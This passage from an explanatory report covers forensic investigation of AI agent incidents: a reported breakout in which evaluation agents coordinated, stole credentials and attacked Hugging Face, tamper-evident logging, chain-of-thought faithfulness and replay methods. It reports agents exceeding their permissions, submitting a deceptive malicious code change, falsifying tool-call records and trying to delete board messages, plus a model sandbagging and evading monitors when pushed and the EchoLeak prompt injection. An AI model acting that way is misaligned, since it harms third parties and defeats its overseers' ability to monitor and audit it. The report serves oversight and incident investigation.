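The investigators also suspect that GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses were biased in the agents' favour, because it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under an innocent-looking description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change, although they had no authority to do so.

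Using GPT-5.6 Sol in the investigation raises another concern, because the same model powered some of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had. Hugging Face avoided this problem by luck, because it didn't know whose model it was investigating when it chose GLM-5.2. When investigators do know, they should have a model from a different developer read at least some of the evidence, although this would not remove errors that both models tend to make.

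If a person reviewed 60 randomly chosen agents from the 700 and agreed that all of them had joined the attack, the share of agents the model had wrongly included would very probably be below 5%. If the share were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Finding agents that the model had wrongly left out would take much longer, because someone would have to read whole transcripts to confirm that they contained nothing relevant.

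Wijk and colleagues think that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in six days. The large patterns they report, such as the rush to join the attack on 11 July, are probably sound because many separate transcripts and messages support them. The individual anecdotes are less certain unless somebody read the original passage.

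### Comparing the three accounts

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 to 13 July | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, almost entirely from 7 July |
| Main question | What did the intruder do? | How did the agents get out, and what should OpenAI change? | How did the agents behave, reason and work together? |
| Main sources | Security alerts and the agents' logs on an outside sandbox | Its own systems, transcripts, and evidence from affected companies | The message board, transcripts and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
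| Outside its scope or reach | The model and its instructions | Hugging Face's internal logs, except what Hugging Face shared | OpenAI's response, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems |

These three accounts do not independently confirm the same facts. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines, and their findings informed OpenAI's report. They did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it.

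The accounts disagree about the purpose of the attack. Hugging Face inferred from the commands that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's conclusion was reasonable given its evidence, and the company presented it as an inference.

The accounts of 10 July also differ on a smaller point. OpenAI describes an agent that found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, while Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found and posted two working ones. These may be separate events or the same event counted differently, and the original messages should show which.

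### The case against the seven kinds of record

| Kind of record | What investigators had | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model context | Transcripts with the models' reasoning | Only OpenAI held them |
| Retrieved material | The notes and files that agents read on the message board | A switch to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July removed the earlier messages from the live system |
| Tool access | Tool calls in the transcripts and commands in the sandbox's logs | OpenAI provided Artifactory for downloading packages, but agents could also reach the internet through it |
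| Identity | Logins, handles and a few signatures | Agents shared and stole logins, and could post under any name |
| Authorisation checks | Refusals by OpenAI's network controls and by Hugging Face's systems | A stolen credential can pass a check just as a genuine one does |
| System state | Artifactory's storage from 5 July, files from the outside account, and Hugging Face's checks of its published software | Each company could examine only its own systems |
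| Human approval | The advice of 27 June not to stop the run, and the approval to restart on 7 July | Judging either decision also requires what the staff knew at the time |

The model's context was the most valuable record because it showed the number of agents, their tasks and their reasons. Identity records were the weakest, and investigators compensated by matching message content against transcripts. Preserving storage on 5 July was a good example of readiness, since OpenAI's responders could not have known that an intrusion into another company would follow within a week.

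### Signals that did not reach the people who could act

OpenAI had several warnings before 11 July:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June responders found agents using Artifactory to communicate and to move through the network.
- On 5 July responders found that somebody had administrator control of Artifactory.

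OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But responders had found one on 27 June, and another team had seen one a month earlier. Without that information, the leaders, who could have insisted on a longer pause, treated the compromise as a set of security flaws to fix, and evaluations resumed two days later.

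These signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Agents in a hacking test are expected to probe computers, so a port sweep would not necessarily have alarmed the on-call staff. The message board should have worried them more, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and no hacking task required them to talk to each other.

Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the intrusion, which came from runs that started on or after 7 July and used a different flaw in Artifactory. But stopping the run might have led OpenAI to discover the agents' administrator control one day after they gained it instead of nine. It would also have given OpenAI two weeks to work out why the agents were cooperating.

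Another delay followed the intrusion. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but agents were still active in OpenAI's systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. OpenAI had run cybersecurity tests that weekend with agents that had already escaped their limits in earlier runs, so it had good reason to ask whether its own agents were responsible, as well as whether the intruder had taken its data.

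OpenAI says it is centralising its incident response. A central team would help only if people send it reports that seem minor to them. When responders open a case about a system such as Artifactory, their software should show them every earlier case about it. Any sign that supposedly isolated agents are communicating should go to someone who can stop the evaluation. If that person lets it continue, they should write down why, and someone else should review the decision the next day.

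## Whether the records are complete and unaltered

The company asked who has been able to alter V7's records since 09:14. It also needs to know whether the records were complete to begin with. Investigators look for four properties in a record, and a record can have some without the others.

| Property | Question | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Did the record come from the system it names? | A digital signature |
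| Unaltered | Is it the same as when that system wrote it? | A hash kept somewhere else |
| Complete | Does it include every event it should? | An independent record of the same events |
| True | Did the events happen as it describes? | The state of the affected system, and other evidence |

Revision 18 of the runbook was authentic and unaltered since its author saved it, but it was wrong about V7. The storage-tools log could be accurate about every call it contains and still lack a deletion that the agent made through a script. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that financial auditors already check separately whether recorded events happened and whether the books include every event.

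### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. This invented example uses three calls from the V7 incident and shortened hashes.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:13:52, list volumes | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 09:14:01, detach V7 | 3fa1 | b82c |
| 3 | 09:14:10, delete V7 | b82c | 60de |

The software computes each hash from the entry's content and the previous hash. If someone changes entry 2 to "detach V3", its hash becomes 17c9, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b82c, and the mismatch reveals the change.

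A more careful intruder would put 17c9 into entry 3 and recompute that entry's hash as well. The altered chain would then be consistent, but would end in e405 instead of 60de. The company could detect this only if it had kept 60de somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.

Three other measures strengthen the chain:

- **Signatures.** The logging program signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't sign altered entries, but one who controls the machine that holds the key probably can.
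- **External timestamps.** An outside service signs the chain's last hash together with the current time. This proves that the chain existed in that form by then, though not when the events happened.
- **Write-once storage.** A hash can reveal that entry 2 has changed but can't restore the original. Write-once storage preserves the original for as long as the storage rules protect it.

Here is what the chain can and can't detect, assuming that the company copied the last hash elsewhere before anyone tampered with the log:

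| What happened | Chain alone | Chain with its last hash kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited entry 2 and nothing else | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edited entry 2 and recomputed the later hashes | Missed | Detected |
| Someone removed entry 3 | Missed | Detected |
| The software never logged a fourth call | Missed | Missed |
| Entry 3 named the wrong volume when the software wrote it | Missed | Missed |

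*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports tests of a working prototype on a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry could expose them. The chain alone also detected none of ten internally consistent alternative versions of the log, while comparison with hashes stored outside the system detected all ten. These results follow from the mathematics, so the tests mainly show that the program works as designed.

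Hashes can also produce false alarms. Brömme notes that two systems may write the same event differently, for instance with the fields in a different order, and so compute different hashes. The company should use one format and keep the exact text that it hashed.

### Why a valid chain may be incomplete

Zhao proves that protecting an agent's own log, however strongly, cannot establish that the log is complete. Suppose the company wants to show that a person approved every deletion, and the log records three volume deletions, all approved. Those may have been the only deletions, or the agent may also have deleted a fourth volume by a route that wrote nothing to the log. The entries, signatures and timestamps would be identical in both cases, so someone who reads only those records can't justifiably conclude that a person approved every deletion.

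Such a claim is easier to refute than to support. One deletion with no recorded approval is enough to refute it, provided that the list of approvals is complete. If the company has lost the approvals for the hour of the deletion, a missing approval doesn't show that the deletion was unapproved.

In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments sent to outside addresses. The mail gateway, which other staff run, recorded four. Comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

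Some experimental evidence supports keeping a second record. Zhao cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into logs that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over those logs flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, and real omissions may be harder to catch than ones researchers introduce.

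### Recording outside the agent's reach

An agent with administrator access to its own machine may be able to alter any log there, so at least one record should come from a system for which the agent has no credentials, preferably one with different administrators. For V7, the storage provider's log meets both conditions. The agent's transcript and the storage-tools log are less independent of each other if the same administrator account can change both.

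*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working gateway that runs on a separate machine, decides whether to allow each tool call, and adds its decision to a hash chain. Kodathala acknowledges that someone with full control of the gateway's database could rewrite the whole log, and that this would be detectable only if the latest hash had been stored elsewhere. The log can also be incomplete without tampering. In tests with two agent programs, the model used their built-in tools when these were still available and never contacted the gateway, so the log would have contained nothing about the action. The company has to turn such tools off, or block the routes around the gateway, before it can treat the log as complete.

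Sequence numbers help reveal entries that go missing after they are recorded. In HANSARD, Sardianos and colleagues propose that each recorder number the events on its channel, so that anyone reading a log that runs 41, 42, 44 can tell that entry 43 is missing. The numbers can't reveal an action taken through a channel without a recorder, because that action never receives one.

The company should compare the agent's log with the independent record and, as Vispute and Kadam propose, look for calls that appear in only one of them. A program with fixed rules should do most of the comparison. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for agents, a language model that judged transcripts missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that fixed rules had found in the server's logs. It missed the same 12 when it was also given those logs. The 27 include only violations that the rules found, so the result doesn't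 measure how many the rules missed.

Two records can also give an estimate of how many events are missing from both. If one record contains *n*₁ events, the other contains *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the total number of events is roughly

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Suppose the gateway logged 180 calls and the services that received them logged 150, with 135 in both logs. The gateway logged 90% of the calls that the services logged, so it presumably logged about 90% of all calls, which puts the total at about 200. Together the logs contain 195 different calls, so about five are missing from both. This estimate assumes that each log misses calls independently of the other. If an agent deliberately avoids both logs, or one network failure affects both, the true total will be higher.

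### Does a blockchain add anything to a trusted timestamp?

Several proposals from 2026 would store hashes of agents' records on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can easily rewrite it. Brömme's proposal responded to the Hugging Face intrusion. The records themselves would stay in private storage, and only their hashes would be public.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare using a blockchain with three alternatives: a signed summary, a timestamp authority and a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but whose existing entries it can't alter unnoticed. They argue that only a blockchain works when the parties to a dispute never agreed beforehand whom to trust. But they tested only the blockchain, so their comparison rests on argument. They say that hash chains with write-once storage are enough for internal audits,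 and that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be simpler and cheaper if the parties have agreed on an auditor beforehand.

A blockchain would add almost nothing for V7, because the company and its storage provider could both accept a timestamp from a reputable outside service. Getting timestamps from two unrelated services would reduce the risk from one of them being dishonest.

A public record can reveal that a company has kept two versions of its log, which a simple timestamp cannot. A timestamp authority will sign any hash it receives, so a dishonest company could have both versions timestamped and later produce whichever one suited it. If the company has to publish every hash in one public place, such as a blockchain or a transparency log, outsiders can see that there are two versions. They must know in advance where the company publishes, even with a blockchain. Bindschaedler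 and colleagues' design requires the company to announce which blockchain account it uses. A blockchain's remaining advantage is that nobody has to trust the operator of a particular log or timestamp service, which could matter between companies in different countries that have no previous relationship.

The cost is small if the company chooses the right network. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that protecting 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. But at one entry per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to alter an entry before its batch was published. The agent's calls to detach and delete V7 were nine seconds apart, so the company should send out a new hash immediately after any destructive call, whichever kind of outside service it uses.

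A published time can also mislead investigators. Brömme points out that it proves only that a record existed by then. If several agents submit hashes at once, fees and delays may determine their order on the blockchain.

Most of this work is at an early stage. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. They tested it mainly on artificial activity, plus 38 events from real programming agents and 100 submissions to a test blockchain, and they explicitly exclude completeness from its goals. Brömme's proposal and HANSARD are designs that nobody has yet built or tested. Zhao has not tested the auditing method on real incidents.

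### How METR and Redwood checked OpenAI's data

The best practical evidence on incomplete records comes from the Hugging Face investigation, because Wijk and colleagues measured how much of the agents' activity their data contained. They initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. Such a search finds only runs that contain something the searcher already knows to look for.

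To test the selection, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the writers of only three of these. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and found the writers of 25%. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the researchers' hundreds of very long transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

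OpenAI next supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. These came from a simpler search for every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location. An outsider can easily see that this rule would leave out runs that never mentioned the board. The researchers repeated their test on the combined set.

| | Selected set | Combined set |
|---|---|---|
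| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Basis of selection | Signs of the intrusion | Mentions of the message board, plus the selected set |
| Tracing test | 25% of about 300 messages about the attack | 93 of 100 messages traced to the exact action, and six more to an agent |
| Estimated coverage | Roughly 30% | A bit over 90% |

There was one message that they could not trace to any agent. They conclude that the agents in the combined set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts end early, and others lost recent activity when the agent's container was reset. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the loss from resets at 3–4%, which is consistent with the tracing test.

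Finding the exact action for 93 of the 100 sampled messages is compatible with true coverage of about 86% to 97%. Finding an agent for 99 is compatible with about 94.5% or more, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. The AI agents that did the tracing may also have made mistakes, although a person can check a proposed match fairly easily by comparing the message with the command.

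With coverage this high, the missing activity is unlikely to overturn the investigation's broad findings, such as the conclusion that hundreds of agents joined the attack. It matters more for claims that something never happened. The researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human and none in which it did so, but a single missing passage could contain an exception. If only 1% of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages came from agents outside the data, those agents would have written about 630 messages.

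The tracing test begins with messages that were still on the board, so it can't reveal deleted messages or activity by agents that never posted. It also excluded files. Agents communicated in other places too, including outside services. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory, and the researchers' own searches suggest that the other channels carried a small minority of the total.

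OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times of individual actions with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them. They tested their estimates against times they already knew, and also asked OpenAI to look up the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the transcript already gave a time, which was correct to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between actions with known times, and the estimates for those were correct to within a few minutes. However, if one estimate in ten were badly wrong, a sample of only ten would contain no bad estimates about 35% of the time. The researchers also warn that some estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be off by hours.

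Over 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool-call records. The falsifications the researchers found were obvious, small-scale tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a successful falsification might leave nothing in the transcript to find. They argue that agents developing such a technique would probably have produced some intermediate cases first. This is reasonable, but it assumes those cases would be visible in the data. A hash chain would not have helped, because it would have preserved entries that were false from the start.

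The researchers also could not rule out changes to the message board. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The researchers had no transcripts of that later break-in. An earlier copy, stored where the agents couldn't reach it, would have shown whether any messages had disappeared.

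The researchers relied on OpenAI's statement that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they noticed no sign to the contrary. Hugging Face's server logs could provide a more independent check, because OpenAI did not select them. An investigator could draw random commands from those logs and look for each one in the transcripts.

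## Finding out why the agent acted

Even with complete and accurate records, the company may not know why the agent deleted V7. The question has four levels, and each needs its own evidence.

| Level | What it explains | In the V7 incident | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | What happened, and in what order | The agent detached V7 at 09:14:01 and deleted it seconds later | The transcript, tool logs and provider's log |
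| Immediate trigger | What set the action off at that moment | Probably the engineer's approval at 09:12 | The model's saved inputs before and after the approval |
| Contributing conditions | What made the action possible or more likely | The lost instruction, the wrong runbook and the broad permission | The saved context, the policy and experiments |
| Origin in training | Why the model tends to respond this way | Unknown | The model's training data, and experiments on the model |

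Where an investigator stops affects who has to change something. A company that stops at the trigger will probably give the engineer more training. A company that goes on to the contributing conditions can change the summarising software, the runbook and the permissions, but only the model's developer can change what the model learned in training.

### System, context and cognitive error

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which treats an accident as the result of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups and list the information that would help test each.

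| Factor | What it covers | Example from V7 | Information that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the software around the model | The summarising software dropped an instruction | Standing instructions, logs of each software component, documentation and change logs |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information the agent used | The runbook listed V7 as disposable | User prompts, outside material, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
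| Cognitive error | A visible failure to notice, understand, decide or carry out | The agent treated a volume it had just detached as unused | The model's reasoning, responses and actions |

The model's reasoning, responses and actions also help with the other two factors. Timestamps, configuration settings and access to the model help too, although Ezell and colleagues want the settings and model access mainly for re-running an incident. They use "cognitive error" to mean a flaw in behaviour and do not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

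One of their examples is EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public information does not establish whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a user's request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The framework is good at producing hypotheses like these, but an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to choose between them.

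### What the chain of thought can show

A model's chain of thought can reveal a false assumption that its commands don't. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents worked out within hours how to generate the "flags", the secret strings that ExploitGym accepted as proof of success. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in an unintended way. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their attempts to get around that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented the check. Hugging Face, which had only the commands to work from, had thought the agents' motive was to steal the solutions.

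An agent's chain of thought is text generated by the model, and it may omit whatever determined the action. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question, then checking whether the model follows the hint and mentions it in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the reordering. It also describes models that invented a derivation to support a planted answer, or corrected a mistake internally without changing the written reasoning.

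A second type of experiment alters the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work in which researchers cut short the reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend much on the altered text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also inserts errors and tracks their effects. It reports that the causal role of the reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. A routine clean-up may be easy enough that a model chooses its action with little help from the written steps.

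Some researchers read the evidence more favourably. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can indeed leave out one influence and still be right about the others. However, this means that an investigator can conclude little from an omission. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the runbook influenced the deletion, and that the model mentions a real influence 20% of the time and never mentions a false one. If the reasoning doesn't mention the runbook, the probability falls only to

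(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

The 20% comes from hints in test questions, so this is only an illustration.

Newer models may provide weaker evidence of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning is less able to detect misbehaviour. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

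These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text. In its evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, an innocent-looking chain of thought from Astra is weaker evidence than one from Sol. OpenAI says developers need auditing techniques that don't rely on the chain of thought alone.

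Astra also uses a looped Transformer, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation without producing any text. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies, which might follow its example and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

An investigator can best use a chain of thought by designing experiments to test it. Suppose the agent wrote, "V7 is on the disposable list and is not attached to a server." The company could test whether the agent still deletes V7 when the list is correct, or when it can't detach the volume first. Sardianos and colleagues take a similar approach in HANSARD, which records an agent's account of its reasoning but doesn't allow it to count as evidence of a cause.

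### Why reading transcripts is not enough

A reader of a finished transcript can see that two things occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from ActBench, a set of safety tests for agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the harmful content had reached the agent through a response from an online service. This figure mostly reflects how the benchmark's designers built it, rather than any special danger in service responses, because 84.6% of all the classified tasks delivered the content that way. After adjustment, the odds of a successful attack were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference.

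Readers of a transcript also tend to blame the wrong step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, imagines a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issues the refund does the harm, but it only carries out the decision made in the step before. According to Shah, language models that read transcripts on the Who&When benchmark identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time at best.

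Replay addresses this problem because it lets an investigator change one thing, run the agent again and see whether the outcome changes.

### Why the same input can produce different outputs

The most familiar reason a model's output varies between runs is sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one partly at random. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

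On a hosted model it often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions affects the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the model's calculations add numbers, which affects rounding. Willison (2025) quotes a paper concluding that outputs vary on nearly all hosted models mainly because load, and therefore batch size, changes. msuiche describes a Thinking Machines Lab test in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

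A company that runs a model on its own machines can avoid both problems. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting that makes outputs repeatable even when the temperature is above 0, if each request has a recorded seed, the number that starts the random choices. The setting slows the model by about 34% on average. Shah also found that a local model's outputs could be reproduced exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. The company in the example has no seed for request 0914-2, so it can't replay that request exactly.

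Tools and documents change too. By the time anyone replays the incident, somebody may have corrected the runbook, and V7 no longer exists. The model may also be unavailable. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the METR and Redwood investigators could not run it.

### Forty replays of the V7 incident

The company can't expect to reproduce the run word for word. It can estimate how often the agent deletes V7 under given conditions. This invented test assumes that the provider still offers model-x-2026-08-12:

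1. The investigators build an isolated copy of the company's systems as they were just after the summary at 09:03, with V7 attached, revision 18 of the runbook in place and a simulated storage provider.
2. They start the agent from the saved context with the original settings. A script gives the engineer's approval, in the original words, whenever the agent requests it.
3. They run the agent 20 times with the recorded summary, and 20 times with "do not touch production volumes" restored to it.

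The agent deletes V7 in 14 of the 20 replays with the recorded context and in none of the 20 with the instruction restored.

The starting point of the replays affects what they test. If they began with request 0914-2, the agent would already have detached V7, so they would test only the final step. Shah recommends looking for the latest step at which a fresh decision can still prevent the harm. To find it, the company could start further batches of replays at 09:06, 09:12 and 09:14.

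None in 20 does not mean never. If the true deletion rate with the instruction restored is *p*, the chance of seeing no deletions in 20 replays is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The company can therefore say, with one-sided 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 14%. It would need 59 replays without a deletion to bring that bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. The result of 14 in 20 is also compatible with a wide range of true rates, from about 46% to 88%.

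The difference between the two groups is still very unlikely to be due to chance. If the instruction had no effect, the probability that all 14 deletions would occur in the 20 replays without it is about 1.7 in a million. Even if the true deletion rates were 46% without the instruction and 14% with it, restoring it would prevent about 70% of the deletions.

The investigators should also rule out the possibility that any added sentence might have changed the agent's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend testing a placebo, such as an instruction of the same length about printers. They also suggest keeping the words the same and changing their apparent source. In an experiment they cite, the rate at which models corrected a false claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when the identical claim was moved between the model's own reasoning and a message from a user or tool. The company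 should therefore put the restored instruction where it would have been if the summary had kept it, because it might have a stronger effect in a more prominent place.

### More than one cause

The 40 replays identify the lost instruction as a contributing cause of the deletion. They do not show that it was the only one, because every replay used the faulty runbook. Suppose the company repeats the test with a correct runbook:

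| | Runbook lists V7 as disposable | Runbook correct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction missing | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Instruction restored | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Restoring the instruction lowers the rate by 70 percentage points, and correcting the runbook lowers it by 65. The two effects overlap because the deletion nearly always needed both faults, so their sum of 135 points exceeds the original rate of 70%.

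Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could appear. The lost instruction raises the deletion rate from 0% to 5% if it comes first and from 0% to 70% if it comes second, for an average of 37.5 points. The runbook error adds nothing if it comes first and 65 points if it comes second, for an average of 32.5. The two averages add up to the full 70-point increase. In an artificial case with two equally responsible steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45. This result is encouraging, but Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

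These shares describe the experiment and don't measure blame. They also leave out the effect of the account's permission to delete production volumes, because the replays held it constant. The company can assess the permission without replays, because the authorisation check follows fixed rules and would have refused the request if the policy had forbidden such deletions.

### Checking the replay itself

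A replay can be wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each state several times. They used a fixed program instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. In all 24 cases, the restored copies had identical hashes and behaved identically to one another. But they behaved differently from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position of the random number generator that decided which tool calls would fail. When they saved and restored that position too, all 24 matched the original.

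An investigator should therefore compare a replay with the original run, not only with other replays. For V7, the simulated storage provider should reproduce the recorded replies to the recorded calls before anyone relies on its replies to new ones. Small mismatches may be harmless, since none of the differences in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test changed the final result. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such mismatches would affect a model's behaviour. They would like every claim about the cause of an agent's behaviour to include a measured rate of agreement between replay and original, and they found no earlier work on agents that reported one.

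### What different levels of access allow

Replays like these require saved inputs and a working copy of the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their August 2026 process model around what an investigator can access.

| Access | Evidence within reach | Typical methods | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black box") | Inputs, outputs, timing and the reported version | Repeated questioning, statistics, and experiments on a substitute model | How the system behaves, but rarely whether the fault lies in the model or its input |
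| Logs and configuration ("grey box") | Prompts, retrieved material, tool calls and authorisation checks | Matching logs, and replaying inputs with one thing changed | How the incident unfolded and which conditions contributed to it |
| Weights and training data ("white box") | The model's internals and the data that produced it | Tracing behaviour to training examples, comparing weights with an earlier version, and looking for backdoors | Whether the behaviour probably came from training |

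In the invented case of the financial firm, replays showed that a suspicious document in the assistant's retrieval store did not reproduce the harmful behaviour by itself. The firm's logs showed that the policy checks had run as configured. These findings narrowed the search, but only the model's provider could look for corrupted training examples.

The ranking of the provider's, firm's and regulator's conclusions in that case comes from a story, not measurement. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". They also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Their overall pattern is plausible, but more access to the model does not always give a better answer. For V7, the company's own logs are more useful than the weights, because an investigator with model-x's weights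 and no saved context would never learn that the summary had dropped an instruction.

The provider would be better placed to explain why model-x relied on a runbook without checking whether the volume was in use. METR wants independent researchers to investigate such questions after serious incidents, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. They would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. They would have to run the models involved, search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see how that changes the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

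Outsiders may not get the access METR wants, and even full access may not produce a firm answer. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about why its April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It suggested that several changes that each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination.

### Grading the conclusions

HANSARD sorts its evidence requirements into four tiers.

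| Tier | Evidence | Strongest claim it allows |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A narrative based on an ordinary log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A protected record, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | A description of what the recorders captured |
| E2 | E1, plus replays with one element removed and a stated margin of error | A cause |
| E3 | E2, plus independent records from another organisation | A named person or organisation |

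HANSARD also handles cases where other agents would have taken the same action, for example if ops-1 or ops-3 would have deleted V7 later that day had ops-2 not done so. V7 would still be deleted in replays without ops-2, so a simple test would clear ops-2. HANSARD would repeat the test with ops-1 and ops-3 held to their actual behaviour, which was to leave V7 alone. V7 would then survive without ops-2, so ops-2 would count as a cause. The finding would also record that investigators had to hold the other two agents to their actual behaviour.

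A further measure estimates how much of the harm came from the combination of agents. Let *v* be the amount by which removing an agent, or a group of agents, lowers the probability of the harm. Then

*ρ* = (*v*(all agents) − the sum of *v* for each agent alone) ÷ *v*(all agents).

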